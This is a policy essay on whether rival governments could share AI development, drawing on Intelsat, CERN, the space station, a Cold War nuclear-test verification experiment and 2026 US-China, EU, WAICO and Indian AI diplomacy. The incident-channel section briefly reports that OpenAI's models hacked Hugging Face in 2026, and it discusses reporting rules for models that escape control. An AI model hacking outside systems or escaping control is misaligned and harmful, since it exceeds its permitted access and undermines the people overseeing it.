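In 1993 CERN released the software behind the World Wide Web, a technology of enormous commercial value, for anyone to use for free. But the web was a by-product, and the governments that funded CERN had never expected to compete over it.

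### Intelsat

Intelsat, by contrast, was founded as a business. The United States and ten other countries, all allies or friendly states, set it up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member, the company Comsat, began with 61% of the votes, Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the rest. Important decisions required 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's share, so Comsat could block anything but needed some support from other members to pass these decisions. MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" has a similar balance, since the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote from other members for a major decision.

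The other members accepted American dominance partly because only the United States could build and launch such satellites, and partly because the first agreement was temporary. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied votes to each member's use of the satellites and capped any one member at 40% of the vote. American allies offered an unequal share in an AI project might reasonably ask for a similar time limit on that arrangement.

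Members of Intelsat, the international satellite communications organization, shared revenue and telephone links, but not the ability to make satellites or rockets. When France and West Germany built a communications satellite, the United States would launch it only if they did not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade Europe to develop the Ariane rocket.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and led a competing organisation, Intersputnik, from 1971. China joined Intelsat in 1977, and MacAskill offers it roughly the same route in AI. By 1977, however, satellite communication was routine, and the service posed no threat to China.

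The 1996 crash of a Chinese rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite showed how close commercial launches were to weapons work. Engineers from Loral, the American company that had built the satellite, helped to review the accident, and the US government accused Loral of passing on know-how that could improve Chinese missiles. Loral paid $20 million to settle the case without admitting guilt, and Congress tightened the export rules for satellites.

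### The Moon and the space station

In 1961 President Kennedy suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries go to the Moon together. Khrushchev replied that disarmament had to come first. Kennedy repeated the offer at the United Nations in September 1963, and the Soviet government never accepted it. Decades later, Khrushchev's son Sergei said that his father had feared showing the Americans how weak the Soviet missile force was, since the same rockets launched spacecraft and warheads. He also said that his father was warming to the idea by late 1963. This is one man's recollection, but the fear is plausible because the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than it claimed.

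Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon landing was unpopular in Washington too. A month after his death, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with any other country without its consent. By then the American and Soviet space agencies had agreed on less sensitive work, such as exchanging data from weather satellites. They docked two spacecraft in orbit in 1975, six years after the Americans had won the race to the Moon.

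The United States invited Russia to join the International Space Station in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the two countries signed the main agreement with Canada, Japan and eleven European states in 1998. The American government hoped to save money and to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for countries such as Iran. Each partner owns the modules it supplies and can refuse to hand over sensitive designs. The American and Russian sections depend on each other for power and propulsion, which makes it hard for either country to leave, and the partnership survived the war in Ukraine.

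China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has kept renewing, has barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies, unless Congress allows it or officials certify that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The exclusion may have protected some American technology, but it didn't stop China from building its own station, Tiangong, which has had a crew on board continuously since 2022. The amendment also shows that Congress could stop American participation in a joint AI lab with a short provision in a spending bill, even if the president had promised to take part.

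### An institute near Vienna and a test in Nevada

In 1972 scientific organisations from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its researchers built computer models of problems such as energy supply and pollution, and published their results. The institute excluded military subjects. Its members were academies of science and similar bodies, which gave governments some distance from it, but the Reagan administration still stopped American government funding in 1982, partly over fears of espionage. Private donors kept the United States involved.

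The institute's best-known success was a model of how sulphur from one country's chimneys falls as acid rain on another. European governments used it to negotiate a 1994 treaty on emissions. Neither side in the Cold War could have gained an advantage by keeping such a model secret, and it was more useful when both trusted it. Some AI safety research is similar, but keeping a frontier AI model secret can give one side an advantage.

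The 1988 experiment dealt with nuclear testing, which was much more central to the rivalry. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not ratified the treaty because of doubts about verification. American officials suspected Soviet violations, but they were relying on earthquake sensors. Shock waves travel more strongly through the rock at the Soviet test site than in Nevada, so Soviet explosions could look larger than they were.

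To settle the matter, each country let the other measure one of its tests, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September. The American method worked as follows:

1. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb.
2. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom upwards.
3. Electrical pulses sent down the cable bounced back from the crushed end, showing how much cable was left.
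4. The speed at which the cable shortened revealed the size of the explosion.

Neither country had to disclose how its bomb worked. The two governments agreed on new inspection rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, is the best precedent for cooperation on verifying AI limits. It shows that rivals can develop measuring tools together even for the weapons they fear most. But the two countries already had a limit on the size of tests, and both had said since 1976 that they were observing it. Inspectors also had to measure a single large explosion at a known place and time, which is much easier than finding a hidden data centre.

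### Have rivals ever shared a decisive technology?

| Project | Rivals that took part | What partners kept back | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | US, China, Russia | Trade secrets, goods under export control | Little military value; commercial value decades away |
| CERN | None at first | Weapons research | Mainly scientific |
| Intelsat | None at first; China joined later | Satellite and rocket designs | High commercial value |
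| Joint Moon mission | None, because it never happened | Everything | Prestige; rockets close to missiles |
| Space station | US and Russia, after the Cold War | Sensitive designs | Some military value |
| Vienna institute | US and Soviet Union | Military research | Mostly public benefit |
| 1988 experiment | US and Soviet Union | Bomb designs | Military, but only for checking |

In these cases, rivals shared either expensive science with little military or commercial use, or tools for checking on each other. The space station is the main exception, since its rockets and engineers had military value. But Russia was brought in when it was poor and the United States no longer saw it as an equal competitor. Intelsat shared something commercially valuable, but among friendly countries. Advocates chose most of these examples because they succeeded, so the history of nuclear weapons is the obvious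 place to look for counterexamples.

Allies have shared decisive technology. Britain, Canada and the United States built the first atomic bombs together, but Congress stopped the US from sharing nuclear secrets with the other two in 1946. British scientists who had worked on the American project helped Britain build the bomb it tested in 1952. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, which can make fuel for power stations or bombs. Their company, Urenco, is still successful, but in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

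Soviet help with China's atomic bomb is the most worrying case for supporters of pooling. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and technical help in building its own. After relations soured, Moscow cancelled the sample in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China tested a bomb in 1964, using uranium from a plant that Soviet engineers had helped to design, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969. They had been allies when the sharing began, whereas the United States and China would start a joint lab already distrusting each other.

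Open cooperation does not reveal what a partner does in secret. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States provided money and many of the leading staff. The campaign eradicated the disease in the 1970s. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, the Soviet military was producing smallpox as a weapon during the same years.

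Governments have seriously considered pooling a decisive technology with a rival at least once. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would destroy its bombs only once inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. It was secretly building a bomb with the help of spies in the American project, and tested it in 1949. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons when it made the offer, whereas in AI it leads China only by months.

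## What the American, Chinese, European and Indian governments want

None of the four governments has made an offer on AI comparable to the American nuclear offer of 1946. Each of them does cooperate with somebody on AI, and how deeply depends on the partner. On the scale that runs from exchanging information to a joint project, their main relationships stood roughly here in late 2026:

| Partners | Deepest step so far | What it involves |
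|---|---|---|
| US and China | Exchange of information, plus one reported common rule | Talks on risks, a channel for AI incidents, human involvement in military decisions |
| China and the members of its new AI organisation | Exchange of information, with joint research as an aim | Open models, training, work on standards |
| EU members with each other | Shared compute for science | Public supercomputers, a pilot research institute |
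| EU and India | Talks about joint research | Possible Indian entry to the EU's research programme |
| US and India | None on AI development itself | An agreement on supply chains |

### The United States and China in 2026

Joint AI research had little support from the American and Chinese governments even before the talks of 2026. In December 2024 they extended their 1979 science agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI.

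Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), and by September the American chips licensed for sale to China had still not shipped. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China therefore has as good a reason to disclose little in the talks as the United States has to attend them.

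Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for trade negotiations in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry counts part of those negotiations as the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Economic officials can agree on a warning system, but they don't run laboratories, so joint research would need other ministries.

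In public, Trump was much less interested in cooperation. That week he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement a few hours later that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi's statement doesn't support Trump's claim that China agreed.

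The two governments published their results on 26 September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders adopted that term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't limit the talks to systems far more capable than people. The eight results on the Chinese list don't include joint AI research.

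Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set a limit on the new forum, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to govern AI.

### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the year, but neither government has defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the governments had still not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

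In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Under the original American proposal, the United States would have to report such an event only if it threatened national security, which officials could easily deny. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests a wider rule that would probably cover the hack. Governments would have a deadline for reporting models that escape or get out of control, and would face consequences for failing to report them.

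The commentary also proposes that the two countries agree on how to classify AI risks and give other countries more of a voice. It quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thinks the state could try out cooperation before the federal government does. The commentary is suggestive at best as a guide to Chinese policy, though it cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side.

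In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a partly different agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would go further than a hotline and could grow into joint safety research, but Bucknall and colleagues saw more risk of helping a rival in this area. The two governments could avoid most of that risk by comparing procedures, such as when a developer should test and who should see the results, while keeping the tests secret.

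The heads of two American AI companies have asked for more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September that countries should start with rules everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. As Roytburg reports them, neither request involves a joint laboratory.

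### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. That Monday the US Commerce Department had announced limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

Accounts differ on what Xi and Trump agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is less definite, reporting that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump as calling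 for cooperation on "super intelligence", but described no specific safety mechanism. The leaders therefore seem to have discussed guardrails without settling what they would be.

Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. His reason, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), was that regulation could harm innovation. He could still make a bargain with China alone without contradicting this position, but that would leave out the EU and India, which would have to live with the results.

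The day after the meeting, Bessent reported an agreement that is missing from Xinhua's account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment would also cover major conventional and cyber operations.

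If China confirms it, this would be a common rule, two steps up from exchanging information, but a weak one. An officer who spends ten seconds approving an attack that an AI system planned is "involved", and inspectors can't tell from outside whether anybody approved it. Neither government has defined a major action. Neither country would give up much by accepting the rule either, because few generals want a machine to start a war without their involvement.

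### Whether the dialogue has met

The September exchange was the first, although the leaders formally set up the dialogue only afterwards. China then scheduled the next one for November, while the White House promised it "by November". On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry spokesperson for a date and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), still gave November as the date. Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

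Officials had hoped for more from the Shenzhen meeting. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited sources who said the meeting might lead to cooperation on AI. Joint research doesn't appear in Xinhua's accounts of either summit, in the American announcements of the dialogue or in Bessent's speech. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were already a large part of the agenda.

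The CBS News report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in September, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Avoiding escalation is a reasonable standard for the AI dialogue too, since a working hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if the two countries never share chips.

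### What each side wants from the other

The American government wants warnings about accidents and wants to stay ahead. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. He also said that the United States wanted to "de-risk" its economic ties with China without decoupling. He said that Nvidia's H200 would remain the best chip Chinese companies could buy, that they had placed few orders for it, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, though he was defending the policy at the time.

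China wants looser chip controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi's main requests at the September summit. OpenSeek would supply China with chips, but American policy was moving towards tighter controls. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks both leaders may prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, which could build trust.

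The United States government accepts shared AI research, but with American companies and allies. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and brings in private companies. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In September and October 2025 the United States also signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that include joint work on AI.

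### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government is more enthusiastic about international AI institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries. Pakistan is a founding member, and no major Western democracy has joined. At the launch conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that no single country should dominate AI.

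Joint research is an official Chinese aim. *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025), a column in the state-owned China Daily, describes an action plan that China published alongside Li's proposal. The plan calls for open-source cooperation, technology sharing, joint research, and help for poorer countries with education and infrastructure. Dzodin compares the proposed organisation to CERN and guesses that Chinese officials had CERN in mind. But neither the column nor the accounts of the 2026 launch describe a shared laboratory like CERN's, a common stock of chips or a plan to train a model.

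Members can instead expect access to Chinese technology and a say in rules and standards. Kapoor and Saad, of the Institute for Competitiveness in India, expect China to use WAICO to influence how other countries govern AI and to extend its technological dominance. They think many developing countries will find the offer attractive because Chinese models are cheap. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.435 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to it and $0.87 per million it produced, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. A job with a million tokens each way would cost about $1.31 with the Chinese model and $35 with the American one, almost 27 times as much.

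A government that builds its public services on cheap Chinese models may later support Chinese positions on technical standards, or hesitate to offend its supplier. But many Chinese models are open-weight, so a country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever China decides, though it would still depend on China for the next version and on some supplier for chips. Another reason for suspicion is that China chose to build a new organisation in which no other member is its equal. Supporters can fairly reply that the United States has a similar programme, which sells allies American chips, models and standards as a package.

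Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The minister presumably had American chip controls in mind, but the objection would apply equally to a US-Chinese agreement to cap training or to MAGIC's ban on large training runs. WAICO's members may therefore resist a halt to AI development even if China comes to favour one. China's draft export controls could cause similar complaints, because they would limit what it can share with WAICO's members.

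### The European Union

EU members already share compute across borders by jointly funding public supercomputers through EuroHPC. Researchers and AI startups from different countries can apply for time on them. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which is useful for science but less than a twentieth of the number planned for Colossus 2 in Memphis. The EU's planned gigafactories would come much closer to what a frontier developer needs.

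Plans for a common research institute are further behind. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute meant to pool compute, data, researchers and funding for AI in science. It grew out of Ursula von der Leyen's proposal for a European AI research council. The pilot received €107 million, about a three-hundredth of the €31.5 billion that Juijn and colleagues estimate for their European institute. The Commission has also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading developers and researchers together. The initiative is the closest any of the four governments has come to proposing a multinational frontier project, but it is for Europeans and is meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

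The EU has made it harder for Chinese organisations to join its research. Since 2014 they have generally had to pay for their own part in EU projects. Under Horizon Europe, the research programme for 2021–27, they can't take part in "innovation actions", the projects closest to a finished product. In 2023 the Commission listed AI among the four technologies it considered most likely to create security risks. Its funding rules for 2026 and 2027 closed additional sensitive topics to Chinese participants.

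By contrast, friendly countries can take part in Horizon Europe. Britain, Canada and South Korea pay into all or part of it, and their researchers compete for its grants on much the same terms as EU researchers. It is the closest existing arrangement to the partnership of "bridge powers" that Abecassis and colleagues want, although its members share research money rather than a frontier model. A larger project could copy Horizon Europe's rules for contributions and eligibility.

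The restrictions on China wouldn't necessarily keep the EU out of a project that included China. The EU already works with China on ITER, under a separate treaty. But the EU would have to want such a treaty for AI, and its recent decisions suggest it sees China more as a security risk than as a research partner.

### India

India's government is trying to build its own AI capacity while keeping several foreign partners. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with ₹103.7 billion over five years, then worth about $1.25 billion. The mission pays for a public pool of chips, shared datasets, training and Indian models. Sarvam AI, one of the companies it supports, presented a model with 105 billion weights in February 2026. The model is far smaller than the leading American and Chinese ones but is designed for Indian languages.

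That budget can't pay for frontier development. It is less than half of the $3 billion that Abecassis and colleagues give as the cost of a leading compute cluster in 2025, and about a fifth of the $6.6 billion they project for a single training run in 2028. For this reason, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposes that India pool its money with Brazil, South Korea and France in a "CERN for AI", as Singh reported in *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* (2026). Brakel thinks that these countries are all attempting the same thing, that none will succeed alone, and that what they want from AI, such as healthcare and personal tuition, differs from what American companies want.

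Pooling would help, but perhaps not enough. If each of the four countries contributed as much as India's mission, they would have $5 billion, which would have bought a leading cluster in 2025 but wouldn't pay for one leading training run in 2028. They would need to spend several times as much or settle for models somewhat behind the frontier. Such models may suit them, since a health assistant in Hindi or Portuguese doesn't need the best model.

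Brakel spoke during the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in Delhi in February 2026. India used the summit to argue that AI should be open and widely shared, and gave more attention to its uses in poorer countries than earlier summits had. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration, whose commitments are voluntary. One commitment is an international network of institutions that use AI for science, which is meant to let members pool some of their research capabilities. The network may become a modest form of shared science, but the declaration gives it no compute of its own. Kratsios told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, so the American endorsement shows that the declaration requires little.

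India also joined Pax Silica during the summit, an American-led group of countries that want secure supplies of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI, with less dependence on China. Membership may help Indian companies buy American chips, but it doesn't give India a share in developing frontier models.

Deciding whether to join WAICO is harder for India. Kapoor and Saad, writing within days of WAICO's launch, say that Chinese open-weight models are cheap and easy to adapt, while American ones may become unavailable, as when the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos. But they also point to India's long history of tension with China. They recommend that India use a mixture of technologies for now and invest in its own for later. Some officials are already wary of both suppliers. In early 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on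 office devices.

India sometimes joins organisations that China leads. It was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and is its second-largest shareholder, but it has stayed out of China's Belt and Road programme, partly because one of the routes runs through territory that India claims. The bank offered India loans and a large share of the votes, and a Chinese AI organisation would presumably have to offer something similar to get India to join.

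India has gone a little further towards joint research with the EU. In January 2026 the two agreed to begin exploratory talks on India joining Horizon Europe. If India joined, its researchers could compete for EU grants and India would contribute to the programme's budget.

India's main contribution to a joint AI project would be people. It has many engineers and AI researchers, including many who work abroad, and its research ties with the United States have weakened but are still strong. It could also offer text and speech in 22 official languages, and a model could be tested in its public services, which have hundreds of millions of users. It has experience as a junior partner, since it builds parts for ITER and is an associate member of CERN. It would bring few chips unless private sites such as Jamnagar took part.

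In return, India would want compute, a vote that doesn't depend only on money, and models that no foreign government can switch off. The last condition is hard to meet under most of the proposed designs. Remote access, which Brundage and Belfield both suggest for some users, would leave India exposed to the kind of restriction it faced with Mythos. A copy of the weights on Indian chips would solve that problem, but the other members would then have to trust India's security as much as their own.
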